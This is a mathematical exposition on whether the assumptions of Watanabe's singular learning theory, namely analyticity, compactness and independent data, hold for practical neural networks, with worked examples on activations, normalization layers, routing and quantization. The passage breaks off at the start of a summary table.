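# Do Watanabe's theorems apply to real neural networks? Checking analyticity, compactness and independent data

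## What Watanabe's theorems say and what they assume

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning behaves as the amount of data grows, for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed it from the late 1990s onward using tools from algebraic geometry. Its two central results are formulas for the probability that a model assigns to its training data and for the model's error on new data.

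Neural networks belong to this class of models. Exchanging two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, and when a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect. Classical large-sample statistics excludes such cases by assuming that a single parameter setting is best and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls models that meet these assumptions regular and all others singular. His examples of singular models include neural networks, normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and reduced rank regression.

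Researchers have since used the theory to study how neural networks work internally. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, describe studies that estimate one of the theory's quantities, the local learning coefficient, in language models with as many as 100 million parameters and track it during training. But Watanabe proved his formulas for models that depend analytically on their weights, with weights in a bounded region and examples drawn independently from one distribution. A network trained in practice may break any of these conditions.

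### Model, posterior, free energy and generalization error

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w). Here x is one example (for a regression network or a classifier, an input together with its output) and w is a vector of d weights, which ranges over a set W. The examples X₁, …, Xₙ come from an unknown distribution q, the data source. Bayesian learning starts from a prior density φ(w) on the weights and reweights it by how well each w predicts the data. This gives the posterior density

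φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) / Zₙ, with Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) dw.

To predict a new example, a Bayesian learner averages p(x|w) over the posterior instead of picking one w.

The average loss of the weights w is L(w) = −E[log p(X|w)], where X is drawn from the source q. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the n training examples. Let W₀ be the set of weights that minimize L, and let w₀ be any member of it. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), which is zero on W₀ and positive elsewhere. If some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly, the source is called realizable, and K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source to the model, a standard measure of how badly the model approximates the source. If the source is unrealizable, K(w) is how much higher the loss is at w than at the best available weights.

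Zₙ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole data set after averaging over the prior, and the free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. The generalization loss Gₙ is the average, over a fresh example, of −log of the probability that the posterior-averaged prediction gives to that example. Its excess over L(w₀) is the Bayesian generalization error. The free energy and the generalization loss satisfy E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ], because Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ is the probability that the posterior-averaged prediction gives to example n+1.

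### The volume law

Suppose someone draws weights at random from the prior. The chance that they come within ε of the best achievable loss is the prior volume

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw, over all w with K(w) < ε.

Watanabe's volume law gives the rate at which this chance shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), for some constant c > 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number that algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity m is an integer between 1 and d. In the regular case, K behaves like w₁² + … + w_d² near its only zero, so the weights with K < ε fill a ball of radius about √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

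The smallest interesting singular case is a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx for an input x, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 on the output. Suppose the average of x² is 2 and the true output is zero apart from the noise. The excess loss is half the mean squared difference between the network and the truth, so K(a, b) = a²b². It is zero on both coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

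Put a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]². Then |a| and |b| are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and V(ε) is the chance that |a||b| < s, where s = √ε. If |a| < s, every b qualifies, and this case contributes s. If |a| = t is larger than s, then |b| must be below s/t, and integrating s/t from s to 1 contributes s log(1/s). The sum is

V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the volume of near-optimal weights in the singular model is about 0.056. For the regular model K = a² + b² on the same square, it is πε/4, or about 0.00008, roughly 700 times smaller.

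The learning coefficient depends on the source as well as on the architecture. If the true output is cx with c between 0 and 1, then K = (ab − c)², which vanishes on a smooth curve, so V shrinks like √ε without a logarithm and m drops to 1. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) works out a variant whose output is b(ax)^r, with r at least 2. Its λ is 1/(2r) when the true output is zero and 1/2 when the true output is any other function that weights inside the square can realize.

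Restricting the volume to a small neighbourhood of one solution gives the local learning coefficient at that solution. In the a²b² example, the point (½, 0) has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, while the origin has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The global λ is the smallest local λ, and the global m is the largest m among the points with that λ.

### The free energy formula and the λ/n law

Under the full list of conditions below, the free energy satisfies

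Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + Rₙ,

where the distribution of the random remainder Rₙ converges to a fixed one as n grows. According to Watanabe, he proved the result in stages: for the average free energy of a realizable singular model in 2001, for the free energy as a random quantity in 2009, and for unrealizable sources (still under one of the conditions below) in 2010. With λ = d/2 and m = 1 the two leading terms reduce to the Bayesian information criterion, the usual formula for regular models.

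At a million examples, the λ and m terms for the a²b² model come to 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3, against 13.8 for a regular model with two weights. The comparison leaves out Rₙ, which could be of similar size. The formula alone doesn't determine how many examples are enough because, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, this remainder is controlled only asymptotically, with no explicit bound at a finite sample size.

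The corresponding law for prediction is

E[Gₙ] = L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The identity between Gₙ and Fₙ makes this plausible, since λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n. It is not a proof, because a remainder that converges can still change by more than 1/n between one n and the next. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the law directly from the shape of the posterior.

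Both formulas concern the exact posterior, so they don't cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, which returns a single weight vector. Even for the weights with the highest likelihood, Watanabe obtains a different expression, which involves the largest value of a random function over the whole set W₀. He notes that these weights give a larger loss on new data than Bayesian averaging does.

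### The conditions

Published versions of the list differ in small ways. The one here combines Watanabe's with the version in an appendix by Hitchcock and Hoogland.

- The data are independent and identically distributed. Each example comes separately from one fixed distribution. In symbols, X₁, …, Xₙ ~ q independently, with the same q for every i and every n.

- The model and the source have common support: every p(·|w) gives positive probability to exactly those examples that the source can produce, so supp p(·|w) = supp q for all w in W. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, use a weaker form, that q(x) > 0 implies p(x|w) > 0. A classifier with a softmax output and finite weights meets the weaker form automatically, because softmax never outputs an exact zero.

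- The parameter space is compact (closed and bounded), has a non-empty interior, and has a boundary cut out by analytic inequalities: W = {w : π₁(w) ≥ 0, …, π_k(w) ≥ 0} with each πⱼ analytic. An analytic function is one that equals its convergent power series near every point. A ball qualifies through R² − |w|² ≥ 0, and a box through one such inequality per weight. Watanabe also assumes that at least one best weight vector lies in the interior.

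- The prior factors as φ(w) = φ₁(w)φ₂(w), where φ₁ ≥ 0 is analytic and φ₂ > 0 is infinitely differentiable. A uniform density on W qualifies, and so does a Gaussian truncated to W. Troiani and Murfet add that the prior must give positive mass to {w : 0 < K(w) ≤ ε} for every ε > 0. A model whose predictions do not depend on w at all breaks this requirement, and λ does not exist for it.

- The log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)] is analytic in w, in a sense that also controls its dependence on x. There is an open set containing W on which w ↦ f(·, w) is an analytic function with values in L^s(q), the space of functions g with ∫ |g(x)|^s q(x) dx finite. Concretely, near each point f is a power series in the weights whose coefficients depend on the example and have finite moments of order s. An equivalent way to put the analytic part is that f extends to complex values of the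 weights near W.

- The model has relatively finite variance: there is a constant c₀ with E[f(X, w)²] ≤ c₀ K(w) for all w in W. All best weights must also define the same distribution, p(x|w₀) = p(x|w₁) for any w₀ and w₁ in W₀.

The required order s depends on the source and the result. Watanabe takes s ≥ 6 for the free energy, while Hitchcock and Hoogland state s ≥ 2. Troiani and Murfet also start at s ≥ 2, but they require the largest value of |f(x, w)| over the complex neighbourhood to lie in L^s(q). They also keep Watanabe's integrability requirement near the optimum, which holds automatically when x takes finitely many values.

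The two parts of the variance condition are connected. Troiani and Murfet observe that at a best weight vector the inequality becomes E[f²] ≤ 0, so f is zero for almost every example and all best weights must agree. The inequality needs checking only near W₀, since on a compact W both sides are finite and K is bounded away from zero elsewhere. Watanabe notes that the condition always holds if the source is realizable or regular. It fails in general when the source is neither, and the free energy then has a different form, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) also states.

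*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) writes the variance condition with q(x) in the numerator of the ratio instead of p(x|w₀). The two versions agree for realizable sources, but the q(x) version can mislead a reader who is checking an unrealizable one. The average of log [q/p] never reaches zero for such a source, so an inequality that applies only where this average is small constrains nothing.

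### Where each condition enters the proof

Dividing the likelihood by that of the best weights gives

Zₙ = exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Kₙ(w) is the average of f(Xᵢ, w) over the data. The first factor produces the term nLₙ(w₀) in the free energy, and all the rest comes from the integral. Common support keeps f finite. Because every example has the same distribution q, the mean of Kₙ(w) is K(w).

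The next step discards weights far from the optimum. Watanabe writes Kₙ = K − ηₙ/√n, where ηₙ is a centred sum over the examples, scaled as in the central limit theorem. Because the examples are independent, ηₙ(w) is approximately Gaussian at each w. Compactness and analyticity in L^s extend this to all weights at once, so the largest value of |ηₙ| over W stays of order one. Weights with K(w) ≥ ε then contribute at most exp(−nε + √n max|ηₙ|), which vanishes faster than any power of n.

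What remains is an integral over weights near W₀, where the zero set of K may cross itself or have cusps. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem of 1964 on resolution of singularities removes this difficulty. For an analytic K there is a change of variables w = g(u), defined on coordinate patches, that turns K into a single product of powers:

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d|

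Here |g′(u)| is the volume factor of the change of variables, b is positive, and the exponents kⱼ and hⱼ are non-negative integers. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) applies Hironaka's theorem to the product of K, the boundary functions πⱼ and the prior factor φ₁, so that they all become products of powers in the same coordinates. This is why the boundary and φ₁ must be analytic. The smooth prior factor φ₂ goes into b. Compactness keeps the number of patches finite.

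A three-weight neural network from Watanabe, with excess loss K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, is an example of the change of variables. On one patch, the substitution is a = u, b = v and c = uv(vt − 1). Then ab + c = uv²t, so K = u²v⁴(1 + t²), and the volume factor is |uv²|. The factor 1 + t² is positive and does not affect the exponents, so K is a product of powers up to that factor.

These exponents determine λ and m through the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. In the new coordinates it splits, up to the factor b, into integrals of the form ∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1), each of which becomes infinite at z = −(h+1)/(2k). The largest such z is −λ, so λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For the three-weight network, u gives (1+1)/2 = 1 and v gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. None of Watanabe's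 other patches gives a smaller number, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with three weights would have λ = 3/2. For a²b², no change of variables is needed. The zeta function is 1/(2z+1)², with a double pole at −1/2, which agrees with the direct calculation of V.

An inverse Mellin transform, which recovers a function from integrals of this type, converts the pole into the volume law. The same argument gives the integral that the proof would have to evaluate if Kₙ were equal to K. In the a²b² example, V has derivative log(1/t)/(4√t), and for large n

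∫₀¹ e^(−nt) V′(t) dt ≈ (√π/4) (log n + 1.96)/√n.

The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is ½ log n − log log n plus a constant, and the first two terms are the λ and m terms of the free energy formula.

The real integral contains Kₙ, and the proof must show that replacing K by Kₙ changes only the remainder. The natural way to measure the fluctuation is to divide it by √K, but on W₀ this gives 0/0. Relatively finite variance resolves the problem. In the new coordinates the inequality E[f²] ≤ c₀K forces f to be divisible by the square root of K, so that f(x, g(u)) = a(x, u) u^k, where u^k stands for u₁^k₁ ⋯ u_d^k_d and a is analytic in u. The network with output abx shows this factorization directly. If y is the observed output, then

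f = ab (½abx² − xy)

E[f²] = 2a²b² + ¼a⁴b⁴ E[x⁴] ≤ (2 + ¼E[x⁴]) K.

The variance condition therefore holds whenever the input has a finite fourth moment, although the L^s condition requires higher moments.

With f in this form, the integrand's exponent is −nKₙ = −nu^(2k) + √n u^k ξₙ(u), where ξₙ(u) is a centred and rescaled sum of the a(Xᵢ, u). Independence, compactness and L^s analyticity make ξₙ converge to a Gaussian random function on all patches together. Substituting t = nu^(2k), and taking u^k positive, turns the exponent into −t + √t ξₙ(u), in which n no longer appears except through ξₙ. Hence

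∫ exp(−nKₙ) φ dw ≈ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) × (a random factor of order one).

Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula, with the random factor in Rₙ.

The λ/n law follows from the same rescaled integral. Gₙ also contains two other random terms of order 1/n, but their averages cancel. Averages are more sensitive to rare extreme examples than limits in distribution are, so the moment requirements are stricter. For regression, Watanabe assumes s ≥ 8 in the theorem and s ≥ 12 in one of its supporting lemmas.

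The regression theorem also covers the tempered posterior, which multiplies the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature. If the noise has variance σ² and the squared error has weight β, n times the excess error tends to (λ−ν)/β + νσ², where ν is a second constant, the singular fluctuation. The ordinary posterior has β = 1/σ², so ν cancels and the limit is λσ². At any other temperature, the limit depends on both λ and ν.

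### What the volume law needs on its own

The volume law follows from an analytic K, a compact W with analytic boundary and a prior of the required form, because resolution and the zeta function use nothing else. Independence, relatively finite variance and moment bounds beyond those that make K analytic matter only for the random fluctuations. A network can therefore have a well-defined λ and m for its excess loss even if its training examples depend on one another or its source lies outside the model. The free energy formula and the λ/n law need all of these assumptions.

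The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, K(w) = |w| has a kink at 0, but with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] it gives V(ε) = ε, so it obeys the volume law with λ = 1 and m = 1. Watanabe notes that the theory still holds if K is the product of an analytic function and a positive one. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) states that compactness matters only if the set of weights that reproduce the source is not already compact. It also reports that suitable analytic bounds on the log-likelihood ratio extend the free energy result to some non-analytic models, including mixtures of normal distributions with a known common variance. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) describes the standard list as blanket conditions, some of which its own results do not need. If a network breaks a condition, the formula may still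 hold, but the general proof no longer covers it, and whether it holds has to be established separately.

### The comparison rule

Computing a resolution is hard for any but the smallest models, and much of the practical work relies on a simpler tool. Suppose that K lies between two positive multiples of another non-negative function A,

c₁A(w) ≤ K(w) ≤ c₂A(w), with c₁, c₂ > 0,

for all w near W₀. Then K and A have the same λ and the same m.

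To prove this, note that if A(w) < ε/c₂ then K(w) < ε, and if K(w) < ε then A(w) < ε/c₁. So the volume for K at level ε lies between the volumes for A at levels ε/c₂ and ε/c₁. Multiplying ε by a constant changes only the constant in front of ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), not the exponents. If A is analytic and K is not, K's volume may keep oscillating between two constant multiples of this expression, but λ and m are still well determined.

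Graziani uses a version of this rule for analytic functions, stated for a threshold equal to 2λ. Watanabe gives a one-sided form, in which λ₁ ≤ λ₂ if K₁ ≤ c₁K₂ and the prior for K₁ is at least a positive multiple of the prior for K₂. So an upper bound on the excess loss is enough to give an upper bound on the learning coefficient.

The two-weight network becomes a classifier if abx is the log-odds of a yes/no label. Suppose the weights lie in the square [−1, 1]², the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the true label is a fair coin flip. The excess loss K is no longer a polynomial. For a single input, the divergence between a fair coin and a coin with log-odds g = abx is ½p(1−p)g², where p is the probability at some log-odds between 0 and g. Since |g| ≤ 1, ½p(1−p) lies between 0.098 and 0.125. Averaging over inputs puts K between 0.098 E[x²] a²b² and 0.125 E[x²] a²b². So as long as the input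 is not always zero, the classifier has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the same as the regression network.

The rule applies only to K, not to the log-likelihood ratio f. It can transfer λ and m from an analytic function to a non-analytic excess loss, but the free energy formula requires a separate argument that the random fluctuations stay under control.

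## Checking whether the network is an analytic function of its weights

Watanabe's condition concerns the log-likelihood ratio f(x, w), but a check can start with whether the network's output, for a fixed example x, is an analytic function of the weights. Inspecting the network's parts usually answers this, because sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. Quotients are also analytic if the denominator is never zero, and square roots are analytic if their argument stays positive. A single non-analytic part usually makes the whole network non-analytic.

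### Activations and attention

Linear layers, convolutions, embeddings, average pooling and residual connections only add and multiply, so they are analytic in the weights. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) lists the common activation functions sigmoid, tanh, softplus, SiLU (also called swish), GELU and Mish as analytic. Softplus is log(1 + eᶻ), SiLU is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

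A function can look smooth on a plot without being analytic. ELU equals eᶻ − 1 for negative z and z for positive z. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0 at z = 0. Softsign, z/(1 + |z|), has a second derivative that jumps from 2 to −2 at the same point.

Softmax attention is also analytic, because it multiplies queries by keys, exponentiates the products and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which is always positive. A fixed causal mask only removes terms from that sum. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a whole transformer's last hidden state is analytic jointly in the weights and the input embeddings, given a finite vocabulary, a finite context length, an analytic activation such as tanh or GELU, and a positive constant in the normalization layers. The final softmax and the cross-entropy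 loss preserve analyticity. So do two common variations, gated MLPs, which multiply a SiLU output by a linear one, and rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that do not depend on the weights.

### Normalization layers

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an activation vector from each entry and divides by √(variance + δ), where δ is a small constant. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by √(mean square + δ). If δ is positive, the argument of the root is at least δ, so both layers are analytic everywhere. If δ is zero, LayerNorm is analytic only where the entries are not all equal, and RMSNorm only where the vector is not zero.

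Whether LayerNorm is analytic also depends on where the constant δ appears. The vector (t, −t) has mean 0 and variance t², so LayerNorm turns its first entry into t/√(t² + δ). With δ = 0 this is the sign of t, which jumps from −1 to 1 at t = 0. An implementation that adds the constant after taking the root computes t/(|t| + δ), a rescaled softsign. One that divides by the larger of the root and δ has kinks at t = ±δ. The layer's name doesn't identify which version a network uses, so a reader has to check the code.

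A small δ makes the layer analytic only at a very fine scale. The function t/√(t² + δ) becomes infinite at the imaginary points t = ±i√δ, so its power series around zero converges only for |t| < √δ, which is about 0.003 if δ = 10⁻⁵. At coarser scales it looks like a jump. The theorems accept any positive radius, however small. (Normalization also leaves the loss unchanged when the preceding weights are rescaled, which is a problem for the parameter space and not for analyticity.)

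During training, BatchNorm normalizes each activation using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. In a batch of two with activations h₁ and h₂, the normalized value for the first example is u/√(u² + δ), where u = (h₁ − h₂)/2. This is analytic in the weights, but it depends on the second example. The theory builds Zₙ from factors p(Xᵢ|w) that each involve one example, and a network trained with BatchNorm has no such factors.

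One way to restore them is to freeze the mean and variance at constant values, as people usually do after training, which turns BatchNorm into a linear map plus a constant. Another is to treat a whole batch as a single example, with n equal to the number of batches. This works if the batches are fixed and disjoint, but not if training reshuffles them on every pass through the data.

### Kinks, jumps and rounding

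ReLU, max(0, z), has a kink at z = 0, and so does leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero. Max-pooling has a kink wherever two entries tie for the largest, because max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a). For a fixed example, these kinks lie on surfaces in weight space where some unit's input is zero or such a tie occurs. The network's output is analytic away from these surfaces, provided its other parts are analytic.

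Routing can make a network's output jump, which is worse than a kink. A mixture-of-experts layer sends each input to the few sub-networks, or experts, with the highest router scores. At a tie, a tiny change in the weights can replace one expert with another that gives a different output, so the layer's output jumps. Weighting each expert by its softmax score doesn't remove the jump, because tied experts have equal weights but still give different outputs. Top-k activations, which keep the k largest entries of a vector and set the others to zero, jump in the same way. Mixing all the experts with softmax weights avoids the jump between experts.

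A jump can change the learning coefficient itself. Suppose a router sends an input x to an expert that outputs 1 if x > b, and to an expert that outputs 0 otherwise. Let the true threshold be 0, let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the output. The network is wrong by 1 whenever x lies between 0 and b, so

K(b) = ½ · |b|/2 = |b|/4.

With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], V(ε) = 4ε and the learning coefficient λ is 1. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) report in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, citing Watanabe's book, that λ is at most d/2 for realizable analytic models, where d is the number of weights. That limit would be 1/2 here, so networks with hard routing can have λ above d/2.

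Quantization rounds weights or activations to a coarse grid. If the network rounds its weights during the forward pass, K is constant on each grid cell. K then takes finitely many values on a compact W, so V(ε) stops shrinking once ε is below the smallest positive value, and its exponent is zero. At larger ε, the volume may still follow the law of the unrounded network. Rounding activations produces jumps at different weights for different examples, as in the router.

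Nikolaou and colleagues say their theorem does not cover transformers that use quantization or non-smooth activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) treats 8-bit and 4-bit activation quantization as non-analytic distortions applied after training. Quantizing a model after training does not affect whether the theory covers the training of the unquantized model. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic also rounds, with a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ at 32 bits, so strictly every theorem in this area describes the network's formula in exact arithmetic.

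### Three different questions about analyticity

So far the example x has been fixed. Two further questions involve the distribution of examples, and the answers can all differ:

- Is f(x, w) analytic in w for each fixed x?
- Is the average K(w) = E[f(X, w)] analytic?
- Does f meet the L^s condition, so that one power series works for all examples together?

The volume law relies on the second property only near the best weights. The general proofs of the free energy formula and the λ/n law rely on the third. To test the third, one can let the weights take complex values near W and check that the largest |f(x, w)| over those weights still has a finite moment of order s. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) assumes this bound explicitly.

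The L^s condition implies the other two properties, apart from a set of examples of probability zero. K is analytic because the mean of a series that converges in L^s is the series of the means. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) uses this step with s = 2, and only near the weights that reproduce the source. The reverse implications fail because each example can have its own radius of convergence, and these radii may shrink to zero across the data. Averaging can also cancel a kink that every example has.

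The check is simpler for regression with Gaussian noise. The network's error is g(x, w) = r(x, w) − r₀(x), where r is the network and r₀ is the true function. If the noise ξ has variance 1, then f = ½g² − ξg, so Watanabe states the condition for g alone. Graziani does this check for models whose output is a polynomial in the weights plus Gaussian noise. For these models, f is a finite sum of polynomials in w multiplied by constants or Gaussian variables, so it extends to all complex weights and has moments of every order.

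### relu(x − b): K has a kink in its second derivative

Let the model be relu(x − b) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with a true b of 0 and x uniform on [−1, 1]. If b is between 0 and 1, the network's error is −x for inputs between 0 and b, and −b for inputs above b. The excess loss is half the mean square of the error:

K(b) = ¼ [b³/3 + b²(1 − b)] = b²/4 − b³/6.

If b is between −1 and 0, the error is x − b for inputs between b and 0, and −b for positive inputs, so

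K(b) = ¼ [−b³/3 + b²] = b²/4 − b³/12.

At b = 0, the value and first two derivatives of K agree from the left and right, but the third derivative is −1/2 on the left and −1 on the right, so K is not analytic there. Murfet and colleagues give this as the minimal example of a ReLU network with a non-analytic K, and conclude that it is strictly incorrect to speak of such a network's real log canonical threshold.

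The volume exponent still exists. On [−1, 1], K lies between b²/12 and b²/3, so the comparison rule gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as for a regular model with one weight. The kink affects only a correction. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], solving K(b) = ε on each side gives

V(ε) ≈ 2√ε + ε/3.

An analytic K that behaves like b²/4 near its minimum would produce only odd powers of √ε, so the ε/3 term comes from the jump in the third derivative.

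The L^s condition fails at an earlier derivative than the analyticity of K does. The derivative of relu(x − b) with respect to b is −1 for x > b and 0 for x < b. Moving b to b′ changes this derivative on a set of inputs of probability |b − b′|/2, so it changes by (|b − b′|/2)^(1/s) in the L^s norm. For s > 1 that is much larger than |b − b′| when b′ is close to b, so no second derivative exists in L^s. For each x other than 0, the output is analytic in b as long as |b| < |x|, but no interval around b = 0 works for every x. The free energy formula still holds in this one-weight example, because classical results for regular models require differentiability only in a mean-square sense.

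Murfet and colleagues also compared estimated learning coefficients for small networks with ReLU and with a sharpened SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−100z)), which is analytic. Each network had two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights. They drew 1000 examples and sampled from tempered posteriors at five temperatures. For three true functions of increasing complexity, the estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 with ReLU, and 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556 with SiLU.

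The agreement between the ReLU and sharpened SiLU estimates is only weak evidence that kinks are harmless in the limit of large n. The two activations differ by at most 0.0028. For five units with output weights no larger than 1, swapping one for the other changes the expected log-likelihood of 1000 examples by less than 0.1. The two models were therefore nearly indistinguishable at that sample size, and their estimates would have agreed even if kinks matter at much larger n.

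### v·relu(wx): K is analytic although the network is not

Now let the model be v·relu(wx), with a true output of zero and the same inputs and noise. If w is positive, only positive inputs activate the unit. If w is negative, only negative inputs do. In both cases half the inputs contribute, and

K(v, w) = ½ v²w² · ½E[x²] = v²w²/12.

This is a polynomial, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as for the two-weight linear network. But for every nonzero x and v, the output has a kink at w = 0, so neither the network nor f is analytic in the weights. The L^s condition also fails, because the derivative of relu(wx) with respect to w at w = 0 is nonzero only for positive inputs from the right and only for negative inputs from the left.

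Averaging removes the kink only because the input distribution is symmetric about 0. If x is uniform on [−1, 2], then K = (4/9)v²w² for positive w and K = v²w²/18 for negative w. The second derivative in w then jumps at w = 0 for every nonzero v. The comparison rule still gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Cutting W along the line w = 0, where every example has its kink, also recovers the free energy formula for this model. The output is vw·max(x, 0) on the half with w ≥ 0 and vw·min(x, 0) on the other half. Both are polynomials in the weights, and Watanabe's theorem applies to each half separately. Zₙ is the sum of the two integrals, both of which have λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the whole model has these values too. No such cut exists for relu(x − b), because its kink is at b = x, which changes with the input. Theorems for general ReLU networks have to cover kinks that move in this way.

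### tanh(wx): every output is analytic and K is not

Let the model be tanh(wx) with a true output of zero, and let x have a standard Gaussian distribution. For each x the output is analytic in w. The Taylor series of the average is

K(w) = ½E[tanh²(wx)] = w²/2 − w⁴ + (17/6)w⁶ − (31/3)w⁸ + (691/15)w¹⁰ − …

The coefficients grow because the Gaussian moment E[x²ᵏ] = 1·3·5⋯(2k − 1) grows faster than any power of a constant, while the coefficients of tanh² shrink only like powers of 2/π. The coefficient of w²ᵏ in K has a size of about

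(2/π)^(2k+2) · 1·3·5⋯(2k + 1).

For k = 4 this gives 10.33, which matches 31/3. For any nonzero w, the terms eventually grow without limit, so the series has radius of convergence zero. K has derivatives of every order at w = 0 but is not analytic there.

Complex weights explain the failure. At an imaginary weight w = iτ, tanh(iτx) = i·tan(τx), which is infinite at x = π/(2τ). Gaussian inputs take values around that point with positive probability, however small τ is, and the mean of tan²(τx) is infinite. Bounded inputs repair this. If |x| ≤ R, the network has no singularity as long as the imaginary part of w is below π/(2R) in size. For x uniform on [−1, 1] the average even has a closed form,

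K(w) = ½(1 − tanh(w)/w),

whose series around zero converges for |w| < π/2.

λ is again unaffected, because K still lies between two multiples of w² on a bounded interval, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With a single input, K is analytic everywhere except at w = 0, but the incoming weights of a spare hidden unit can be zero in a best solution.

The free energy proof uses the L^s condition, which fails for tanh(w·x) at every w when there are two or more independent Gaussian inputs. Some input vectors x are very long and almost perpendicular to w, and for these a tiny imaginary change in w moves w·x to the singularity of tanh at iπ/2. In this model K depends only on the length of w, and it is still analytic at every nonzero w.

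The activation function matters when inputs are unbounded. The sigmoid, softplus and SiLU have singularities at ±iπ, which cause the same problem as with tanh. GELU has no singularities at finite complex values, but it grows along the imaginary direction roughly like e^(τ²x²/2). For one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs, the L^s condition then holds as long as the imaginary part of the incoming weights has length less than 1/√(2s), which is about 0.29 for s = 6. Deeper GELU networks need a separate argument, because a second layer applies the same growth to values that are already very large.

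Models that output a mixture of distributions can also lack a common radius of convergence. Watanabe discusses p(x|a) = a·p₁(x) + (1 − a)·p₂(x), whose log density ratio is not analytic at a = 0 in general, and proposes replacing a and 1 − a with α² and β², where α² + β² = 1. This keeps the density positive for small real α of either sign. But if the source is p₂, the coefficients of the series in α still contain powers of p₁/p₂ − 1, so the L^s series has a positive radius of convergence only if p₁/p₂ is bounded.

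### When checking each example is enough

For bounded data, answering the first of the three questions nearly answers the other two. Suppose the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, W is compact, and every part of the network is analytic jointly in its inputs and weights. Then each pair (x, w) has a positive radius within which the output extends to complex weights. Because both sets are compact, one radius works for all pairs, and the output is bounded on a slightly smaller region. It follows that f has moments of every order for regression with Gaussian noise and is bounded for a classifier with a softmax output. In both cases, the L^s condition holds for every s, and K is analytic.

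Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so image classifiers built from analytic parts meet this requirement. Kurumadani's results for three-layer networks assume inputs with bounded support. Gaussian inputs mostly appear in synthetic experiments, including some by Murfet and colleagues, and in those cases the input distribution should be checked separately.

Language models are an even simpler case. A finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many sequences. Around any given weights, the power series for each sequence has a positive radius of convergence, so the smallest of these radii is also positive. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues, together with the finite-alphabet version of the conditions in Troiani and Murfet, therefore implies that on any compact W, a transformer with analytic activations and a positive constant inside its normalization roots satisfies the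 L^s condition for every s.

The answer for ReLU also changes when there are only finitely many possible inputs. Suppose the model is still relu(x − b), but x is −½ or ½ with equal probability. For |b| < ½ the network outputs 0 at the first input and ½ − b at the second, so K = b²/4, and all three answers are yes on W = [−¼, ¼]. The kinks are now at b = ±½, where the loss is not minimal. In a larger network the same holds near any weights at which no hidden unit receives exactly zero for any possible input. A hidden unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero receives zero for every input, and a network with more units than it needs usually has loss-minimizing weights that include such a unit.

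### Verdicts by component

A "yes" below means that the network is analytic in its weights for each fixed example. If W is compact and the inputs are bounded or finite in number, K is also analytic and the L^s condition holds.

| Component | Analytic for a fixed example? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, convolutions, embeddings, residual connections, average pooling | Yes | Nothing further |
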